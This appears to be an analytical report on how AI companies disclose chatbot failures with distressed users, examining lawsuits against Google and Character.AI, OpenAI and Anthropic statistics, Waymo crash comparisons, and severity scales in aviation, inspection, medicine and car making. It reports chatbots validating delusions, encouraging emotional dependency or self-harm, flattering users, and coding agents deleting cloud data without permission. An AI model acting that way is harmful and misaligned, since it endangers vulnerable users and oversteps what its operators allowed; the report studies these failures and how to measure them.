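These ratings are judgements, and another reader might change several of the "partly" entries. For example, Google gets a "partly" for separation in 2024 because it said that the message broke its policies, which a dull or clumsy answer would not do. Such changes would still leave the rate column unfilled. xAI said how long the faulty behaviour lasted, but a duration of 16 hours doesn't show how many posts were bad.

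The bottom row also shows a limit of the scheme. Google's reply about Emma gives the least information of the five, but it is probably less misleading than the reply about Gavalas, because it doesn't add that Google's models generally do well in such conversations. It is closer to the child who says nothing about the cake than to the one who says he had dessert, although the remark about safeguards brings it slightly closer to the second child.

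### What companies say before anything goes wrong

Companies write about safety in general far more often than they respond to a particular harm. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed 75 safety documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers searched each company's website for words like "harm", "trust" and "accountability" and kept 25 results per company, including policy updates, help pages and opinion pieces. They coded each document for what it covered and how the company presented it.

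De and colleagues distinguish responsibility, which concerns what people should do in future, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. The companies wrote a great deal about responsibility, which they divided among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but they were vague about accountability. Google, for instance, promised to help shape "responsible governance, accountability, and regulation" without making clear who would face consequences when its systems hurt someone.

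The study also found that the companies gave themselves "leeway for failures" by stressing how unpredictable AI is. OpenAI warns in one document that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". This is true, and pretending otherwise would be worse, but the warning prepares readers to see any later failure as another example of that unpredictability, even if the company could have foreseen it.

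An early admission of imperfection can also count against a company. Garcia (2025), whose son Sewell died after using Character.AI's chatbots, told US senators that the company's founder, Noam Shazeer, had said the technology "was not perfect". She offered this as evidence that the companies "knew exactly what they were doing". If a company knew before release that its product was flawed, people will want to know which flaws it knew about and why it thought they were acceptable, and repeating that the product is imperfect doesn't tell them.

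In the same documents, the companies discuss biological weapons and other catastrophic risks at length, and Anthropic compares its safety tests to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights for new aircraft. Google's statement about Gavalas was mild even though the industry has words for grave harm. The companies seem readier to use those words for disasters that might happen than for the death of a particular user.

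De and colleagues used critical discourse analysis, a method for finding ways that language maintains power, so they were always likely to find some. They acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and can't be generalised. They collected the documents by July 2025, before the Gavalas and Emma suits, and chose general safety material instead of replies to incidents. They suggest surveys and experiments to find out how audiences respond, but did not run any.

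### What legal caution can explain

A company that has just been sued has good reasons to say little. Its lawyers will worry that the family could use any admission in court. The facts may be unclear, especially on the first day. And readers shouldn't expect a few lines for the press to classify severity the way a risk report would.

Legal caution is a good explanation for why companies leave out the cause. If Google had written that Gemini's memory made the delusion worse, the family's lawyers would have quoted it in their next filing. OpenAI's behaviour fits this explanation. It frankly described the update that made its model more agreeable when it wasn't facing a lawsuit over a death, but blamed the user when responding to one. However, this is only one company, and the two situations differed in other ways. For example, a faulty update is easier to explain because the company knows what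 it changed and when.

Legal risk is a weaker explanation for the missing remedy. In US federal courts, where the Gavalas case is, the rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, so that companies won't be afraid to fix things. A published analysis of the failure might not be protected in the same way, so a careful lawyer could still prefer a vague promise. But Google could have announced a specific new safeguard with less legal risk than explaining the failure in detail.

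Uncertainty about the facts also explains why Google didn't give a cause. Gavalas was going through a difficult divorce and faced a criminal charge, and no company could work out in a day how much its chatbot had contributed to his death. But Google did say that Gemini had clarified that it was an AI and had referred him to a hotline many times, so it had evidently looked at the conversations closely enough to describe what its product did right. A company that waits for the facts before discussing its product's failures should also wait before defending the product.

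The link in Google's statement could have led to results for the model Gavalas used, if Google had any. Google may have left out a rate to keep the statement short, since the denominator would need explaining, but using the existing link would have added no length. Companies can produce such figures. In October 2025, OpenAI had estimated how many of its users have conversations with signs of a mental health crisis.

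None of these reasons explains why Google did not mention the death or distinguish it from smaller failures. To say that a man has died and that his father blames the product is to report the lawsuit, not to concede it. Google could have written something like this:

> Jonathan Gavalas died by suicide, and his father alleges that Gemini contributed to his death. We treat any failure that could contribute to a death as the most serious kind. We do not yet know whether our safeguards failed in this case. We are reviewing how they work in long conversations and will publish what we find.

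This version is shorter than the original and admits no fault. Lawyers might object to the last sentence, because the findings could help the family, but they would have less reason to object to the first three. A spokesperson might reply that everyone reading the statement already knew about the death. That is a fair objection to the first sentence but not to the second, since readers can't know how a company ranks its failures unless it tells them.

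Lawsuits may not fill the gaps either. Google and Character.AI settled with the teenagers' families in January 2026, and Angelo reports that the filings contained no admission of liability. A settlement spares a family a trial, but it can also end a case before anyone has publicly established what went wrong. The few sentences the company issued on the first day may then remain its fullest public account of the death.

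## What company statistics on rare, severe conversations show

None of those statements gave a rate, but OpenAI published estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI described conversations that raise concerns like psychosis or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare".

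ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so about 560,000 people (0.07 percent) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million (0.15 percent) showed signs of suicidal planning. By November 2026 the weekly total had reached 1.2 billion, according to the research firm Sacra. At the same percentages, those groups would number 840,000 and 1.8 million, though the percentages may well have changed, since both the model and its users have.

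"Extremely rare" and "more than a million people a week" describe the same conversations, and the experiments on percentages and counts suggest that readers will find the count more alarming. Journalists quickly converted the percentages to counts. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* also added the three groups together to get nearly three million people. That total is too high because, as OpenAI noted in a footnote, some people show more than one kind of sign.

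### People in distress and failures by the model

OpenAI's percentages measure the share of users who have these conversations. Someone who tells ChatGPT that she is planning to end her life counts towards the 0.15 percent whether the chatbot persuades her to call a crisis line or makes things worse. Some of these conversations may do a lot of good.

OpenAI counted signs of illness without establishing their causes, and many of these people would have been ill that week even if they had never opened ChatGPT. In *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, Landymore treated the figures as a measure of harm done by ChatGPT. He called them perhaps the clearest insight yet into how common "AI psychosis" is, meaning crises that develop after a flattering chatbot has validated someone's delusions. He also put the number of users confiding suicidal thoughts at 2.4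 million, twice the correct figure, possibly because he included the people with signs of emotional attachment.

He is partly right, because the product probably causes some of the exposure, though OpenAI's figures can't show how much. Nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. If a chatbot feeds a delusion for weeks, as the Gavalas family alleges Gemini did, the user may end up in the exposure count because of the chatbot's earlier failures.

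The exposure figures are also uncertain. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough of the conversations it is looking for, and it compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose such a test catches 99 percent of sick people and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy ones. Among a million people, it would flag 99 who were sick and about 10,000 who were well. OpenAI's detection may be much better, but the post gives neither a false alarm rate nor an estimate of how many distressed people the system misses.

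### The number a reader needs

To work out how often ChatGPT gravely fails people in distress, you would need to multiply three numbers:

grave failures = exposure × failure rate × share of failures that are grave

OpenAI reports how often these conversations occur, but only how much the failure rate changed. After an October 2025 update to GPT-5, the rate of replies that "do not fully comply with desired behavior" fell by an estimated 65 percent in conversations about suicide and other mental health problems, and by about 80 percent in those about emotional reliance. OpenAI doesn't give the rate before or after the update, or the share of failures that were severe.

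A 65 percent fall in failures could leave thousands of grave failures a week or only a few dozen. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, which Gizmodo converted to nine million messages a week. Suppose ChatGPT had been failing on 10 percent of them. The update would bring that down to 3.5 percent, or 315,000 failures a week, and if one in 100 was grave, there would be 3,150 grave failures. If ChatGPT had instead been failing on 1 percent of these messages, and one failure in 1,000 was grave, about 32 grave failures a week would remain. Both sets of failure rates are invented, but both fit everything in the post.

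### A hotline number and an encouragement

OpenAI trains its models to direct suicidal users to crisis lines, so a kind and sensible reply that omitted one would presumably fail to "fully comply". The measure would count that reply as one failure, the same as a reply that encouraged suicide.

The 65 percent fall therefore doesn't show what happened to the encouragements. They could even have become more common, just as the hypothetical System B's grave errors doubled while its total errors halved.

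Still, the worst replies likely became rarer too, since they are probably the easiest for a grader to recognise and for training to discourage.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives limited evidence about severe failures because it separately scores responses to requests for self-harm instructions, where a failure is more likely to be grave. On a set of deliberately hard cases, the failure rate fell from 19.5 to 11 percent, a drop of 44 percent. That improvement is real but smaller than 65 percent, and results on hard cases don't tell us what happened in ordinary conversations.

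The wording is also mild. In an earlier post, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had reduced "non-ideal model responses in mental health emergencies" by more than 25 percent compared with the older GPT-4o. "Non-ideal" could describe either a clumsy sentence or a reply that pushed someone closer to suicide, so the statistic presents even severe failures as ordinary imperfections.

Clinicians sometimes disagreed even about whether a reply was desirable or undesirable. They agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time, while two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The clinicians may have disagreed mostly about mild failures, in which case a separate count of grave ones would be more reliable than the total, but OpenAI didn't break the disagreements down by severity.

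### Why the test scores look worse than ordinary use

OpenAI also reported that the updated model complied with its policies in 92 percent of test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and in 91 percent of those about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying the 9 percent noncompliance rate for suicide and self-harm by 1.2 million people, which gives 108,000, is therefore not a valid way to estimate how many suicidal users ChatGPT fails each week.

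Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate progress. If a teacher builds an exam from questions that one pupil got wrong, almost any other pupil will do better on it. OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and the August version of GPT-5 scored only 27 percent on the mental health test. An increase from 27 to 92 percent means 89 percent fewer failures on the test, compared with an estimated 65 percent fewer in real traffic.

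Anthropic's scores for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 depend heavily on the test. The model responded appropriately to 98.7 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 78 percent of longer conversations. When it continued real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly, it responded appropriately 73 percent of the time. None of these scores measures how often the model fails ordinary users, and Anthropic doesn't report how bad the failures were.

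OpenAI still deserves credit for its post. It kept the three topics separate, gave shares of both users and messages, and warned that its estimates might change substantially. Most of the criticisms above are possible only because OpenAI published numbers and explained their limits, whereas Google's claim that its models "generally perform well" is too vague to check.

### From relative changes to actual rates

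Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) referred to the "extremely low prevalence of undesired model responses for sensitive situations", again without giving a rate. In the October post, "extremely" had described the distress rather than the failures. A reader who remembered that post could easily have thought its 0.15 percent figure was the evidence for the new claim.

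In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published rates of bad replies in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to label the bad ones. After release, they checked their forecasts against real traffic. For GPT-5.4, they analysed about 700,000 conversations from March 2026. Out of every 100,000 replies, 3.7 gave unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide, 5.2 reinforced or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and 32.1 encouraged harmful dependency or something similar.

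These definitions are much more informative than "do not fully comply", since a missing hotline number would not normally meet any of them. But the new rates are shares of all replies, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. The last column of the table divides these rates by OpenAI's 2025 exposure figures, but the result may not reliably show how often ChatGPT fails people in distress.

| Topic | Messages showing signs, per 100,000 (2025) | Failing replies, per 100,000 (2026) | Failures divided by exposure |
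|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 10 | 5.2 | 52% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 50 | 3.7 | 7% |
| Emotional reliance | 30 | 32.1 | 107% |

A failure rate of 107 percent is impossible, so the two sets of figures can't be combined to calculate one. They cover different models, periods and portions of traffic, and use different definitions. A chatbot can also encourage dependency in someone who has shown no sign of it. The 52 and 7 percent figures are too unreliable to quote for the same reasons. OpenAI could calculate the correct rates by counting distressed conversations and failures in the same sample.

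Williams and colleagues also excluded several kinds of traffic from the rates, including Temporary Chats, which people may prefer for sensitive subjects. If the grading model wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 100,000, those errors would account for more than a quarter of the self-harm figure.

Even so, a hard test missed an increase that appeared in real traffic. The rate of replies encouraging harmful dependency rose from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4, about three times what the researchers had forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of emotional reliance in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 on that test, with 98.5 percent of its replies complying compared with 95.3 percent.

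The reverse can happen too. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update from August, the new model scored 90.1 percent on a similar self-harm test, down from 96.7 percent for the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies during online experiments and said it would investigate the disparity.

### Severity within failures

OpenAI does not divide failures by severity in any of its figures on distressed users, although it does so for coding agents. The GPT-5.6 system card grades the agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Severity may be harder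 to grade in a conversation about suicide, where the harm depends on the person's state of mind, but a rough scale would still separate a reply that omits a hotline number from one that encourages suicide.

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs or values, or leads them to act against their values. A Claude model rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the scale runs from giving accurate information to confirming delusions or inventing facts. The table uses approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

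| Type of potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Distorted actions are the most common of the three types overall, at about 1 conversation in 33, but the rarest among severe cases, where distorted beliefs are more than four times as common. If Anthropic had published only a total for each type, distorted actions would have looked like the biggest problem. Anthropic said that severe cases occur "very rarely" but added that even a very low rate affects a substantial number of people, so it did not use rarity purely as reassurance.

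The severe class is still broad. Anthropic's example is Claude confirming, without caveats, a user's belief that they have a rare disease, which is much less serious than feeding a psychotic delusion. The ratings also measure the potential for harm, not whether harm occurred. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that people had acted on what Claude told them, such as sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it, but they could not confirm what happened outside the chat.

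User complaints would not have revealed many of these cases. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

The study also rated how vulnerable each user seemed, separately from what Claude did, and found severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe distortion was more likely when users were more vulnerable, but Anthropic's summary doesn't give the rate of severe distortion among the most vulnerable users. That rate would let readers combine exposure, failure and severity from a single set of conversations. Google does not appear to have published comparable figures for Gemini.

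## Comparing AI failures with human error

Even if a company published how often its chatbot gravely fails people, readers would need a rate to compare it with, and the obvious choice is the rate for humans. Saying that people make mistakes too doesn't distinguish trivial errors from fatal ones, but there is a serious argument behind it. People often fail gravely, and if an AI system does so less often than the people it replaces, using it prevents harm. A public that dwells on the system's rare disasters may then keep the safer option out of use.

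Supporters of driverless cars make this argument most clearly. Jonathan Adkins runs the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state road safety offices. In its *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he complains that people expect the cars to be flawless while accepting human driving that kills more than 36,000 Americans a year. "Progress, not perfection, must be the standard", he says, and he warns against overreacting to "a single viral video". CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) also says the cars only "need to be measurably better than human drivers". David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is more careful, saying in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than people "on a limited scale".

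Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, modelled 500 scenarios for how driverless cars might spread and improve. Their report, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, found that introducing the cars sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. But such a model relies on an assumption about how safe the cars are when they first arrive, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular car is ready.

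A single accident can end a self-driving car programme. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, report that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes shut down. But Cruise is a poor example of panic ending a programme that was safer than human drivers, because the public mileage figures were too limited for outsiders to work out how often its cars crashed, and the federal regulator found that Cruise had not fully reported the accident.

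### What a fair comparison needs

AI and human failure rates are comparable only when the AI system and the people do the same job. A driverless taxi on the same streets as human drivers comes close. But someone in despair who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning might otherwise have talked to a therapist or to nobody. The chatbot's failure rate could look terrible compared with a therapist's and acceptable compared with having no one to talk to.

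Both sides also need grading on the same severity scale. NOHARM did this for physicians and models, but GDPval graded only GPT-5's failures.

Even identical failure rates in every severity class would not make AI failures equivalent to human error, because the two could still differ in how many failures somebody catches in time and how many people a single fault affects.

### Mistakes nobody is watching for

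In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI errors differ from human errors in "their weirdness", not in their frequency or severity.

People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, in clusters, and more often when they are tired. Someone who is bad at calculus will usually admit it. Institutions design their checks around these patterns. For example, casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff mark the correct limb before an operation. A language model's errors seem to occur at random, and its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones. Schneier and Sanders warn that a model may correctly explain what makes a product profitable and then make a basic error about what money is.

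How often people catch errors affects harm, even when the errors are equally frequent and severe. Suppose a pharmacist and a chatbot each recommend a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers. The pharmacist's colleagues catch nine in ten of her errors, perhaps because she hesitates when unsure, while the chatbot's users catch only half. The chatbot's dangerous advice then gets through five times as often.

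Schneier and Sanders give examples rather than measurements, and they wrote about the models of January 2025. Their claim that AI errors don't cluster is hard to reconcile with the maths experiment in which most of one model's failures on a problem involved the fraction 2/7. Both observations could be right, because a cluster around 2/7 would look random to a person checking the answers. The frequency and severity of errors also clearly differ in some comparisons of AI and humans, such as that between Waymo's cars and human drivers.

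AI failures also resemble human error in some ways. The wording of a question can drastically change a model's answer, just as it can change people's answers in opinion polls. Users can also check a model by asking it the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which few people would tolerate being put through.

### One fault in millions of copies

That check works best on random errors. It is much less effective against errors a model makes consistently, which can affect everyone who uses the model.

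Imagine 1,000 pharmacists who each advise 1,000 patients about the same drug. Each pharmacist has a 1 percent chance of having learned the wrong maximum dose, independently of the others. On average, 10 pharmacists will have it wrong and 10,000 patients will get bad advice. The total will rarely be far from that, with a standard deviation of about 3,100 patients.

If one model with the same 1 percent chance of having learned the wrong dose replaced all the pharmacists, the average number of patients given bad advice would still be 10,000. But there would be a 99 percent chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 1 percent chance that all million patients do. The pharmacists and the model would look equally safe in a comparison of average error rates.

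A second opinion also helps less when it comes from the same model. The chance that two of these pharmacists are both wrong is one in 10,000, but a patient who asks the model twice still has a one in 100 chance of being misled both times.

A fault in a shared AI model will rarely reach every user, because the model's answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance. People share faults too, for example when a whole profession learns from an outdated textbook. A developer that finds a fault in a shared model can fix it for everyone at once, whereas somebody would have to track down mistaken pharmacists individually. For a rare fault with grave consequences, the main concern is how many people it harms before the developer notices.

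Car regulators are used to defects that affect many cars because the cars share a part or program. They can recall those cars, but there is no equivalent for bad drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes that the federal database of driverless car crashes was meant primarily for tracking defects and enforcing recalls.

### Waymo's crashes by severity

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the most detailed comparison by severity. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The table shows Waymo's figures for how many vehicles were in crashes of each kind per million miles. The categories overlap, since a crash that seriously injures someone also counts as an injury crash.

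| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The bottom row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even the upper end of its margin of error, about nine, would be roughly 85 percent fewer. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that Waymo's September update was the first to also give the number of crashes avoided, such as 841 crashes with injuries. Readers therefore get a percentage, a count and the denominator, more than any of the chatbot companies' incident statements gave them.

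The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Drivers don't tell the police about roughly 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate. The company makes no such adjustment for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably makes those two comparisons a little less favorable to its cars.

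Teoh and colleagues, who work for IIHS, checked Waymo's record with a different method. Federal rules had required driverless car companies to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

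In that study, Waymo's advantage was larger for crashes that hurt people than for crashes overall. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts the same pattern in Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, which had 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

Waymo's safety record is also weaker for some types of crash. Its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up about half of their injury crashes. Other drivers may have caused most of these. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the other vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit the other vehicle twice.

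### How much depends on the benchmark

The choice of human benchmark can greatly affect the comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study's is 1.27. The two cover different years, and the IIHS benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding areas and does not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo does better than human drivers on both, by 90 percent on its own benchmark and by about 76 percent on the IIHS one. If its lead had been narrow, the choice of benchmark could have determined whether Waymo appeared safer than human drivers.

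The two groups of drivers also differ in other ways. Nearly half of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car, which leaves fewer people to injure. Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that new cars like Waymo's are much safer than the average car on the road, which is about 12 years old. Night driving probably counts against Waymo. The share of its miles driven overnight is four times the average person's, according to Waymo (2026), and crash rates are generally higher late at night.

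The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than that doesn't make a car "safe". Their comparison shows what would happen if Waymo's cars replaced typical driving on the same streets. A sober, attentive driver would gain less from taking a Waymo than the table suggests, and nobody has the mileage data to calculate how much less.

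Waymo's staff developed the method, published it in peer-reviewed journals, and run the page that reports the results. The crash data come from mandatory federal reports, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is a valuable but not fully independent check, since it relies on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily, and two of its authors had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. Other driverless car companies publish little or no mileage data, so nobody can do the same calculation for them.

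### Why deaths need more miles

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries. If the count left out deaths, a car that killed people instead of injuring them would look very safe.

Human drivers in the IIHS study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about one fatal crash in the 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's cars were in none, but cars as dangerous as human drivers would also have been in none about a third of the time.

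Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes on average, and a car half as deadly would be in about three. But a car no better than a human driver would be in three or fewer about 15 percent of the time, so a count of three could easily be luck.

By the rule of three, a company's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse than a national average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND used that average in the calculation reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Showing that the cars are twice as safe as human drivers would take about 844 million miles without a death, according to *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025). That figure includes a safety margin that doubles the distance.

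Waymo also pools crashes from many software versions, on the grounds that each version alone would have too few. It relies on testing before release to decide whether a new version is safe. Its margins of error assume that crashes are independent, but a fault in a new version could affect the whole fleet at once.

### When an average picks the wrong side

Waymo's results show that comparing crashes by severity can help an AI company, since a single figure for all crashes would have understated the safety of its cars. For another product, a single figure could hide a danger. A chatbot could make half as many mistakes as human advisers overall but a greater number of grave ones.

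The number of failures depends on the amount of use as well as the failure rate. At the rates in the table, a Waymo could drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before the number of injury crashes rose. Taxi use is unlikely to grow that much, but use of a free, always available chatbot might. If the chatbot failed people in distress a fifth as often per conversation as their friends do, but had ten times as many conversations with them, there would be twice as many failures. There might also be far more good conversations, which a fair comparison would count.

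Nothing OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has published about distressed users includes a human benchmark. Researchers could produce one by giving the same long conversations to chatbots and trained crisis-line volunteers, then having clinicians grade the replies without knowing which were which. The volunteers would make mistakes, some perhaps grave, and the chatbots might well do better.

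## How other industries classify failures by severity

Grading a chatbot against crisis-line volunteers would require a severity scale that both sides accept. Aircraft makers, factory inspectors, drug companies and car makers have used severity scales for decades. These industries differ in which failures they class as most serious and in what a company must then do about them.

### Aviation: a permitted probability for each class

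An aircraft manufacturer begins by listing failure conditions, the states a fault could put the aircraft in, such as losing all hydraulic power during landing. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts these conditions into five classes by severity. The worse the effect, the less often the condition may occur.

| Class | Typical effect on people | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
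|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from rough arithmetic. Older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, started from the historical rate of serious accidents, about one per million flight hours. Regulators attributed roughly a tenth of those to aircraft systems, so they set a target of one per 10 million hours for all systems combined. They then assumed, without counting them, that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target among these conditions gives each a limit of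 one per billion hours, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains.

The guidance also defines an "extremely improbable" condition as one that engineers do not expect to occur during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. OpenAI gave no such definition when it wrote of the "extremely low prevalence" of bad replies.

This definition accounts for how much a system is used, which a probability alone does not. If a fleet flies 10 million hours a year, a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour will occur about once a century. A chatbot that handles a billion messages a day and fails catastrophically once per billion messages will have about one such failure a day. Its failure rate would have to be thousands of times lower to meet the aviation definition.

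An aircraft manufacturer must show that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable and that no single failure can cause it, however unlikely that failure is. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one contaminated fluid supply could stop both, the FAA treats that as a single failure. A chatbot company that uses one model to check another's replies would also have to consider whether both could fail for the same reason, since models with similar training may miss the same danger.

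Engineers estimate these probabilities by combining the known failure rates of individual parts. Demonstrating them in flight would take three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three. The FAA warns that calculation alone is generally not enough for catastrophic conditions. Software is even harder to assess, because testing every state of a complex system may be impossible. For such systems, the guidance calls for a development process whose rigour depends on how severe a malfunction would be. The same approach could apply to a language model even if nobody can calculate its failure rate.

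### Manufacturing inspection: different limits for different defects

An importer who orders 5,000 electric kettles will usually have an inspector check a sample, normally 200 kettles under the international sampling standard ISO 2859-1. Inspectors commonly sort defects into three classes. A critical defect, such as a live wire touching the metal casing, could hurt someone. A major defect makes the kettle unusable or hard to sell, and a minor defect is something like a scratch.

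The importer chooses a separate limit for each class of defect. Common limits for consumer goods are 2.5 percent for major defects, 4 percent for minor ones and zero for critical ones. Under the standard's tables, the order then passes with up to 10 major and 14 minor defects in the sample, but is rejected for a single critical defect, such as a live wire.

Suppose a sample from one order has 8 major and 12 minor defects, while a sample from another has only one defect, a live wire. The first order passes and the second fails. If the inspector reported only total defects, the second order would look better, with 1 defect instead of 20.

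An order can contain critical defects even if a sample shows none. If 70 of the 5,000 kettles had live casings, a sample of 200 would miss all of them about 6 percent of the time. Manufacturers of electrical goods therefore often run a basic safety test on every unit and reserve sampling for defects that aren't life-threatening.

### Medicine: faster reports for serious harm

Drug regulators call an adverse event serious if it results in death, puts the patient's life in immediate danger, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or causes a birth defect. Other events count if doctors judge that they put the patient in comparable danger. In drug safety, "severe" describes an event's intensity, so a mild heart attack is serious but a severe headache usually isn't. This report uses "severity" in a sense closer to what regulators call seriousness.

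The class determines how quickly a company must act. After a drug goes on sale in the United States, its maker has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about an event that is both serious and missing from the drug's label. Most other events go in a periodic report, due every three months at first and later once a year. In clinical trials, the deadline shortens to seven days for an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening.

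A company selling a drug must report such an event whether or not it believes the drug was responsible. Under the same regulation, filing the report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may still deny that it did. This is a practical answer to the legal caution that makes AI companies say so little after a death, since drug companies have to file even though they face lawsuits too.

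The FDA sorts recalls of faulty products into three classes. Class I products have a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II products may cause temporary or reversible harm, or have only a remote chance of causing serious harm. Class III products are unlikely to harm anyone. The FDA assigns the class, so the manufacturer can't choose a milder one.

The FDA's Class II recall category, like a single error rate, groups a product that will probably cause a passing rash with one that has a small chance of killing someone. A patient who hears only "Class II" can't tell which risk the product carries, but can look up the reason for the recall, which the FDA also publishes.

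### Car making: multiplying severity away

Car engineers use a method called failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists everything that could go wrong with a part and decides what to fix first. For many years, teams rated each fault from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplied the ratings:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Occurrence is how often the fault is likely to arise. Detection is how likely the company's tests are to miss it, so a 10 means they almost certainly will. The highest possible score is 1,000.

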